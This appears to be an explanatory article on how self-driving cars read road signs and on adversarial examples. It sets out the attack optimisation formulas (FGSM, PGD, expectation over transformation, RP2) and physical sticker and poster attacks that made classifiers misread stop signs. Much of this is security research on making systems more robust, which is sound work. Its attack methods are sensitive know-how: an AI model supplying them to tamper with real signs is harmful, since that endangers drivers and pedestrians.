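# Road-sign recognition in self-driving cars: adversarial examples, mud and other obstructions

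## How a car reads a road sign

Traffic sign recognition finds road signs in a car's camera images, identifies them, and passes the result to the driver or the driving software. It is now common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use a windshield camera for this purpose. In the European Union, technical rules have applied since July 2022 to intelligent speed assistance, a system that shows drivers the speed limit and reacts when they exceed it.

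The neural networks that read road signs make mistakes. Researchers have caused these deliberately with stickers, posters and projected light, and mud, snow, glare and worn paint cause them by accident. How much a mistake matters depends on what the car and driver do next. If the network misreads one image, the car can still show the right speed limit by using other images. If the car does show the wrong limit, a driver who has seen the sign can still follow the correct one.

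### From the sign to a label

Light from the sign passes through the windshield and the lens to an image sensor. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe how the camera turns this light into a picture in *SoK*, a survey of security research on car cameras. The sensor's light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart, so they are covered with colour filters, most commonly in a repeating square of one red, one blue and two green. Many sensors read the picture out line by line. A chip or program called the image signal processor then estimates the missing colours at each pixel, so the red ring of a speed-limit sign is already partly an estimate when a neural network receives the picture. The processor also corrects tone, reduces noise, and may shrink, crop or compress the result. Software further along adjusts the exposure for the next picture.

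Two kinds of model work on the finished image. A detector searches the whole image and returns the position and type of each object in it. A classifier takes a picture that a person or another program has already cropped to one sign, and returns the sign's type.

*DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, used an older method that finds signs and classifies them in separate steps. A geometric routine looked for circles among the edges in the image, the software cut out and resized each circle, and a classifier gave the crop a score for each sign type. If the best score fell below a threshold, the software discarded the crop as a false detection. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) instead uses one network to locate and classify signs together. One-stage detectors like this, such as the YOLO family, are fast. Two-stage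 detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object and then examine each one. They have a reputation for accuracy. Outsiders do not know which design a given production car uses, because manufacturers keep the software closed.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete sign-recognition pipeline, Edge-TSR, that runs on a small computer similar in cost and power to a car's camera module. Its detector only draws a box around each sign. The software then widens each box by a fifth of its size on every side to include some of the surroundings, and a classifier assigns a probability to each of 41 sign types. A tracker links the boxes of the same physical sign from one frame to the next.

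The system then chooses each sign's label by voting across frames. It runs the detector on every third frame, keeps the last five classifier results for each sign, and outputs the most frequent label. Once a label has enough votes and a high enough average confidence, the system locks it. Because a wrong label can also lock, Mishra and colleagues let the system replace a locked label, but only after repeated and more confident evidence for another type. Voting and locking raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Some production cars keep a detection for longer, until the car has passed the sign's position.

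The car may also compare the camera's result with a map. EU rules allow a speed-assistance system to use observed signs, signals from roadside infrastructure, map data, or a combination. Their preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) gives a real numerical speed sign precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This makes sense where roadworks have changed the limit since the last map update. But a camera-based system has only its own reading of the sign as evidence, so a misread sign could override a correct map.

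### What the car does with the label

In driver assistance, a human supervises and remains responsible. The simplest output is a symbol on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a speed-assistance system to show the limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or try to hold the car at or below it. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

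A car has to recognise a stop sign before reaching it, but it can show a new speed limit as it passes the sign, because the limit starts there. Wang and colleagues tested four recent cars, and the three that read speed limits showed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. The EU rules allow a delay of up to two seconds after the sign, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h.

Some driver-assistance systems can stop the car at a stop sign. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page in the Model S manual, describes one that works with cruise control or automatic steering. Using its cameras, GPS and map data, the car displays a red line at the planned stopping point and slows to a stop. The driver presses the accelerator to continue. Tesla holds the driver responsible for stopping throughout.

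In automated driving, no human supervises the car within the conditions it was designed for, and the sign goes to the motion planner, the software that chooses path and speed. The planner needs to know both the sign's type and whether it applies to this car. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chip supplier Qualcomm that uses cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It detects signs up to 200 metres away and labels each with how much of it is covered, whether its face is readable, and whether it is relevant. The pipeline filters out signs that are more than 100 metres away, face the other way, or are too far from the car's lanes on the map. At 30 metres per second, the planner has 3.3 seconds before the car reaches a sign 100 metres away.

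Deciding whether a sign applies to the car is hard. A car that correctly reads the 60 on an exit ramp but applies it to the motorway will slow down in the wrong place. The better of two lane tests kept 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant really were. A further classifier, which checks whether the sign's content applies to the car's course, has to reject the irrelevant ones.

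### Errors, and where they start

A sign reader can miss a sign, detect one that isn't there, or assign the wrong type to a real one. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false detections but also discards more real signs that are small, dirty or dark. Missing a stop sign leaves the car at speed, while a false detection of one makes it brake unnecessarily. Tesla warns drivers that the car may ignore an intersection hidden from the camera and may slow unexpectedly after a false detection. How serious a wrong type is depends on which signs are confused. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is much more serious than reading 80 as 90.

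The cause can lie in four places:

- **The sign's surface**, which may carry mud, snow, stickers, graffiti or faded paint.
- **The air and light between sign and car**, including fog, rain, low sun, and a beam that someone projects onto the sign.
- **The camera glass**, meaning the lens and the piece of windshield in front of it, with its dirt, water, ice or scratches.
- **The model**, which may err on an image that a person would read without trouble.

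A recognition failure can involve both the sign and the model. For example, a sticker designed to fool a network sits on the sign's surface but exploits a weakness in the model. Kühr and colleagues also list attacks on the sensor's electronics and on the image processor, which come between the glass and the model.

The car may or may not alert the driver to these failures. The EU rules require a constant warning light when a fault stops speed assistance from meeting its requirements. A covered sensor counts as such a fault, but a passing obstruction such as sun glare does not. The system must give a different signal when it has no limit to show for certain other reasons, and it must put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays. These requirements don't help much when the car misses a single sign, because the camera is working and the display still shows the previous limit, with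 nothing to mark it as out of date. Tesla's stop function has the same problem. The only indication of a missed stop sign is the absence of a red line, which the driver has to notice in time.

### The last fifty metres

Wang and colleagues found that their test cars picked up signs from roughly 50 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 108 frames in that time.

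The width of the sign in the image follows from simple geometry:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of the sign ÷ distance

Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a sign 0.6 metres wide. (These are illustrative values, but realistic ones. Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* gives about 50 pixels for a 0.9-metre sign at 30 metres with a real dashboard camera, where the formula gives 60.)

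| Distance | Time left | Frames left | Width of sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7.2 s | 216 | 12 pixels |
| 50 m | 3.6 s | 108 | 24 pixels |
| 25 m | 1.8 s | 54 | 48 pixels |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 22 | 120 pixels |

Half of the 108 frames show a sign less than 48 pixels wide. The large, detailed views all come at the end, when it is almost too late to respond to a stop sign and motion blur is at its worst. The sign also grows much faster as the car gets closer, widening by about a fifth of a pixel per frame at 50 metres and by nearly six pixels per frame at 10 metres. Trackers that assume steady motion handle this acceleration poorly. In tests by Lazar and colleagues on difficult scenes, two standard trackers kept fewer true signs than the single-frame detector had found (68% and 69%, against 73%). A tracker that modelled the acceleration raised the figure to 74%.

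The faster a car travels, the fewer frames its camera captures of each sign. At 130 km/h, it captures about 42 over the same 50 metres. Lazar and colleagues report that their pipeline missed 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on highways, and they attribute much of the difference to the shorter time in view.

The same patch of mud or low sun can spoil all 108 frames, so they are not independent chances to read the sign. Voting over frames removes only errors that change from one frame to the next.

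### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the research on sign recognition relies on two public sets of images. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) presents the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which holds 51,840 cropped pictures of German signs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime driving in 2010. The American counterpart, LISA, has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 US types on 6,610 video frames, some in grayscale, with signs as small as 6 by 6 pixels (UC San Diego, *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*). LISA provides whole frames with each sign's position marked, so it can be used to train a detector as well as a classifier. The two sets are not interchangeable, and Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, who nearly doubled LISA's size, caution in *Detection of US Traffic Signs* (2015) that a system that works well in Europe may not work in the US.

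GTSRB became famous for a contest in which neural networks classified road signs more accurately than people. Thirty-two people, each shown 400 cropped images alongside enlarged and contrast-enhanced copies, averaged 98.84% correct. The best single person, who classified all 12,630 test images, reached 99.22%. The committee of neural networks described in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reached 99.46%. It misclassified 68 images, which is about half the average human error rate. The best entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, stands at 99.71%.

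These numbers are weak evidence of how well a car would read signs on the road, mostly because of how Stallkamp and colleagues built the set. Every test image is a crop around a real sign, so the test leaves out the hardest part, finding the sign, and doesn't measure how often a system would miss a sign or detect one that isn't there. The researchers discarded any sign with fewer than 30 images, which removed brief glimpses, and any class with fewer than nine signs, which removed rare types. The set includes no night driving. The score also treats all mistakes as equal and counts images instead of signs. The committee failed on half the images of one overexposed right-of-way sign, and those failures made up more than 15% of its errors.

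Mishra and colleagues directly measured the gap between performance on selected images and on video. They tested three published sign detectors on still images from night-time roads in India, then on the videos from which the stills were taken. The detectors worked on whole images, a harder task than GTSRB's. The camera, routes and weather were the same in both tests, but the still set excluded frames with severe glare or blur. On a standard detection score with a maximum of 100, the detectors' scores fell from 90.0 to 60.5, from 90.8 to 70.5, and from 94.5 to 65.7.

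A low score on individual video frames does not prove that a car will misread signs in practice, because the car only needs the right answer by the time the sign applies. Lazar and colleagues report that their full pipeline missed 0.49% of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries. However, this is a supplier's result on its own data, and the pipeline used lidar as well as cameras. The figure also excludes cases where the system detected a sign that was not there or got the type of sign wrong.

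## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formal version, the attacker starts with a picture x that the model reads correctly, such as a crop of a stop sign, and adds a perturbation δ, a list of small changes to the pixel values. The model has a loss function L, a number that is small when the model confidently gives the true label y and large when it doesn't. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss on ordinary pictures. An attacker leaves the model as it is and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write this as an optimisation problem:

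choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and "speed limit" would then be the correct label.

Which changes count as small depends on the norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a faint pattern over the whole picture counts as small. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure, L0, is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed, which suits a sticker better.

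Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. The most common limit on changes to these pictures is 8/255 in the maximum norm, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

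An error can also be defined in more than one way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare three tests: the model's answer has changed, the answer is wrong for the altered picture, or the answer is wrong for the original picture. For an accurate model and a small perturbation, the three tests nearly always give the same result. Their results differ when the change is large enough to alter what the picture shows. If someone repaints a 30 sign as a convincing 80, a model that answers "80" has changed its answer and is wrong about the original sign, but it is right about the repainted one.

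### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, such as reading a 30 speed limit sign as 80. Targeted attacks need larger perturbations, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the increase was modest and shrank as image resolution rose.

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the model. A black-box attacker doesn't, but may be able to submit pictures to the model and see its outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. An outsider who attacks a production car is normally a black-box attacker.

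Such an attacker can still build their own model for the same task, called a surrogate, and attack that. This works when the adversarial example transfers, meaning it also fools the target. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that models with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Transfer is common but not certain, and its causes are part of the dispute over why adversarial examples exist.

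### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can calculate how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. This list of responses is the gradient, and backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, also computes it cheaply for the input. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, whichever increases the loss. In one test on handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the altered digits easily.

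One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. The iterated form takes many smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The projection Π brings the picture back within the limit after each step. With the maximum norm, it cuts any change to a pixel value that is larger than ε back to ε. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and steps in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss for that label.

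PGD is very effective against networks with no special protection. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a standard network that classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. A 100-step targeted attack with a limit of 8/255 cut its accuracy to 0.7%. When an attack fails, the picture may still be vulnerable, because the search covers only some of the permitted perturbations and a better search might find one that works.

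### How small changes add up

A linear model shows how such a faint pattern can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the score is above a threshold, the model classifies the image as a stop sign, and otherwise as something else.

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels square, about the size of a sign seen from just under 40 metres in the earlier camera example. With three colour values per pixel, it has 3,072 inputs. Suppose also that some weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01, and that the attacker changes each input by 8/255, or about 0.0314.

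If the attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions push the score the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and one standard deviation is:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

Both patterns change every input by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. If the score is 0.5 above the threshold, the aligned pattern reverses the answer, while random noise would do so only if it lowered the score by 29 standard deviations. The ratio grows with the size of the picture, reaching 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks.

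Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap when they trained digit classifiers on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of gradient-sign examples, because the noise almost never resembled the aligned pattern.

The calculation applies only to small changes that are independent from one input to the next. Stronger noise does cause errors, and the calculation doesn't cover mud, which changes whole patches of neighbouring pixels together.

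### Three older explanations

**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks fail for the same reason as the linear model. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small aligned changes add up in real networks too. Their main evidence was the success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reported measurements showing that image networks behave almost linearly close to a picture in which they recognise an object. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted.

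Tanay and Griffin, who wrote that paper, disagreed with this explanation. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), they objected that many linear classifiers aren't vulnerable, and that the altered pictures that fool the others look very different from those that fool deep networks. The worked example helps to show why many aren't vulnerable. Genuine differences between signs add up over the inputs, just as the attack's changes do. If two sign types differed by 0.3 at every input, in line with the weights, their scores would differ by 9.2, and an attack that shifted the score by 0.96 would rarely matter. The attack works only if the model relies on patterns in which real pictures differ very little.

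Measurements of deep networks are also evidence against the strict version of the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the gradient-sign direction, where the theory requires them to be linear, than in random directions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found a similar difference in networks trained to resist attacks, although their outputs stayed close to a linear approximation over moderate distances. Approximate linearity explains why a gradient step is a good guide for the attacker, but not why networks rely on such fragile patterns.

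**Predictive features that people don't use.** In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation for adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the true label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards a network for using every feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then reverse the faint features while leaving the visible ones unchanged.

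In their central experiment, they took each training picture, chose another class at random, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then changed the picture's label to match. A picture of a cat still looked like a cat to a person, but its label might now be "truck". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

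The new network did well, and when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, theirs scored 62.0% on ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. They also repeated a harder version, in which every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 33.4%. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must contain information useful for classifying real pictures.

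This would also explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint features. But not all adversarial examples work this way. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran made some that fool one network without fooling others trained the same way. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such examples, and the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged Nakkiran's result and did not claim that non-robust features were the only cause.

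*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues, however, that these features are useful only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, and not under other training methods. That weakens the claim that they are real properties of the pictured objects, but it gives little reason to think sign classifiers are safer, since they usually train on labelled examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the features may not be entirely alien to people, because many of them are small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers.

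**Ordinary error in high dimensions.** Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples need no special cause. Models make some errors on noisy pictures, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a low error rate means that there is an error close by. For a linear model the relationship is exact:

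d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the Euclidean distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each input, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean picture. With 3,072 inputs, a typical noisy picture is much further from the clean one, at 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An optimiser can therefore cause an error with a much smaller change than random noise typically makes, because it can move directly towards the nearest error.

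Ford and colleagues tested several networks and found that, for most pictures, the nearest error was about as close as the error rate in noise implied.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are just more of the usual test errors. It is less of a problem for Ford and colleagues, whose argument concerns errors in noise. Adding noise during training removed most of the adversarial errors in the same study, as that argument would predict, but it doesn't explain why networks make those errors in noise when people don't.

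Other researchers tried to prove that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Their theorems assume that pictures of each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this on three sets of real and AI-generated images and found that the images were packed into tiny regions of that space. As a result, one well-known bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, which made it useless as a prediction. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. For one unprotected classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell tenfold as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. High dimension clearly matters, but the proofs don't explain why. The study doesn't settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data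 or the design of the networks.

### Where the debate stands now

Researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues reported no consensus in March 2026, and Elimadi still called the question open that August in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Recent work has tended to combine the older explanations or look for a mechanism that underlies them.

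Crawford and colleagues argue that there are two kinds of adversarial example, those that exploit predictive features and those that exploit quirks of a single trained network, which they call bugs. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changed the copies' outputs substantially, they assumed it exploited features that all the networks had learned. When perturbations were limited to 1/255, 64% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. If this holds more widely, an attacker who can make larger changes is more likely to produce an attack that transfers to other networks. However, the copies had the same design and training data as the target, while a carmaker's model may share neither with an attacker's surrogate.

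A newer proposed explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that an attacker nudges many overlapping features at once, and the small effects add up much as they do in the linear example. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of this training on superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

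*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. The superposition explanation is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi proposes that training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

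Salvatore and colleagues look instead at all the images that a network would confidently assign to a class, including ones that look like noise to a person. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every picture, so a small change to a picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional sets, though even the best networks' sets had far more dimensions than natural pictures. This is weaker evidence that extra dimensions make a network easier to fool than it seems, because a network that is hard to fool will probably accept fewer strange images, whatever the cause of its resistance.

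### Whether the change has to be invisible

Many papers include "imperceptible" in the definition of an adversarial example. This restriction is useful because nobody can dispute that the true label is still the same when the change is invisible. But researchers also use the term for the stop signs in well-known attacks, which have conspicuous stickers on them.

Gilmer and colleagues argue against the restriction. They define an adversarial example by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, and treat visibility as one of several limits an attacker may face. Some attackers need a change that nobody can detect. Others only have to preserve the content, avoid suspicion, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and some face no limit at all. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to use undetectable changes and didn't find a convincing one. Norms are also a poor guide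 to what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large perturbation.

The US standards agency NIST also uses a broad category, evasion attacks. SecurityWeek reports that NIST's taxonomy describes these as altering an input to change a system's response, and that one example for self-driving cars is confusing lane markings, which would be in plain view.

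A definition based on intention alone is too broad for road signs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. By their definition, the bagged sign could count as an adversarial example. It makes more sense to reserve the term for changes optimised against a model, whether or not people can see them. An optimised sticker pattern can mislead the model while people still read the sign correctly, but a bag hides the sign from both drivers and cameras.

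## Perturbations that work on real signs

Many perturbations that work on an image file, where an attacker can set every pixel directly, fail on real signs. At the roadside, the attacker can change only the sign or the light falling on it, and the car's camera photographs the sign from distances and angles that change with every frame.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how much of the effect disappears. They cut the stop signs out of 100 photographs and computed perturbations against YOLO, whose inner workings they knew. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which is like photographing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by an iterated gradient attack. At 1.5 metres, it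 detected 28% and 27%, respectively. Two other attack methods also lost their effect at the longer distance. The comparison at 1.5 metres is weak because YOLO detected so few of the unaltered prints, but the results still give reasonable support to the researchers' conclusion that a car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances.

### What the pattern has to survive

Cameras lose fine detail with distance. In the earlier camera example, one pixel covers half a centimetre of the sign at 10 metres and 2.5 centimetres at 50, so a pattern of one-centimetre black and white squares shows up at 10 metres but blurs into grey at 50. Coarser patterns stay visible from farther away. In the A4 tests, one set of coarser patterns, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5.

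Viewing angle and lighting also change the image. From the side, the sign and the pattern on it look narrower. Sun, shade and headlights change their brightness and colour, and the camera then adjusts both.

Printing alters a perturbation because a printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and it reproduces some others inaccurately. A camera may also fail to record a faint perturbation at all, so a physical pattern usually has to be much stronger than a digital one.

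A sticker can also alter only the sign itself, while a digital attack can alter the whole picture, including the trees behind the sign. This makes the pattern hard to conceal. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives two reasons: attacks on detectors need large changes that a camera can pick up, and road signs have such plain designs that large changes stand out.

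### Optimising over many views

The usual solution is to optimise one pattern for many views at once. Researchers call this expectation over transformation:

choose δ to minimise the average, over views t, of L(view t of the sign with δ added, y′)

Here y′ is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label. At each step, the software draws a batch of random views, adds the current pattern to the sign in each, and calculates the gradient of the loss. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

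Averaging removes changes that work in only one view. If brightening one patch of the sign lowers the loss by 3 in one view but raises it by 1 in each of four others, the average loss rises by 0.2, so the optimiser won't brighten the patch. It will make a different change that lowers the loss by only 1 in each of the five views.

The pattern is robust only to the range of views used to optimise it. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked a version of Faster R-CNN whose inner workings they knew. They varied the sign's position, rotation and size during optimisation, but didn't simulate the distortion of a sign seen from the side. They photographed three printed adversarial stop signs from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away. At the steepest angle, 60°, the detector recognised all three as stop signs.

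Making a perturbation more robust also makes it more conspicuous. Chen and colleagues altered a sign so that the detector would report it as a person, making one version with a strong pattern and one with a faint pattern. The strong version worked from 13 of the 15 positions and the faint one from 2.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

The best-known attack on road signs is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. It chooses the pattern δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

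λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over pictures xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps the pattern where there is a one and deletes it where there is a zero. It confines the changes to the sign's surface and can also shape them. Eykholt and colleagues shaped them to look like graffiti because they thought people see graffiti so often that they ignore it.

The first term is the size of the masked pattern, measured by a norm and weighted by λ. A larger λ therefore gives a subtler pattern.

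The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products. If a colour matches a printable one, that distance is zero, so its product is zero too.

The third term makes the attack work. The function f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the classifier's answer is from that label. The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture. For example, if the sign is rotated in the photograph, Tᵢ rotates the pattern by the same amount. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they expected simulation alone to miss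 some physical effects.

The researchers trained two classifiers as targets for their attacks. One recognised 17 American sign types from LISA with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on GTSRB, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and reached 95.7%. The researchers designed the attacks with full knowledge of both models. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60° to the side. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 32 km/h, then classified every tenth frame.

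| Pattern | Classifier | Label the attacker wanted | Photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style lettering on a stop sign | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
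| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA | Stop | 11 of 15 | not tested |

A photograph counted only if the classifier correctly read an unaltered sign from the same position, so the failures came from the patterns rather than difficult views. The paper gives the drive-by results as percentages without the number of frames.

The famous 100% therefore refers to 15 photographs and one classifier. Some of those results were close. At 1.5 metres and 45°, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Both classifiers were also less accurate than the contest-winning networks described earlier. More importantly, the researchers cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, which a car can't do.

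Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that covering the stop sign would have been much easier. But people can still read a sign with stickers on it, so they are less likely to report or replace it.

### The dispute over detectors

In October 2017, the Illinois group behind the A4 tests challenged RP2 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on RP2's photographs and drive-by videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues did no statistical test because they considered the result clear enough without one.

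They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool. Cropping closely around a sign and resizing the crop cancels most of the effects of distance and angle, so the images given to RP2's classifier varied much less than a detector's would. Those images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on an area of at least 64 by 64. A detector's boxes rarely fit the sign exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. Finally, a detector can use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

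Edge-TSR, described earlier, finds signs with a detector and names them with a separate classifier, so an attack on the classifier alone could give a correctly detected sign the wrong type. Lu and colleagues therefore went too far in arguing that attacks on sign classifiers pose no particular threat, on the grounds that no application needs to classify closely cropped signs. A detector's crops would be less exact than hand-made ones, but the stickers still often worked when Eykholt and colleagues cropped their pictures semi-randomly. They produced the intended label 70% of the time on the LISA classifier and 60% on the GTSRB one. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% on LISA and 100% on GTSRB.

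A more basic limitation of the October test was that nobody had optimised RP2's signs against YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The test therefore showed that the patterns didn't transfer, not that detectors were safe. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical sign that could fool a detector.

Three of them supplied some evidence themselves two months later. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns against Faster R-CNN, with full knowledge of its internals, using frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They printed three of the patterns and drove past them. Two had little effect on the detector, but the third, which was extreme, had more. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary sign nearby.

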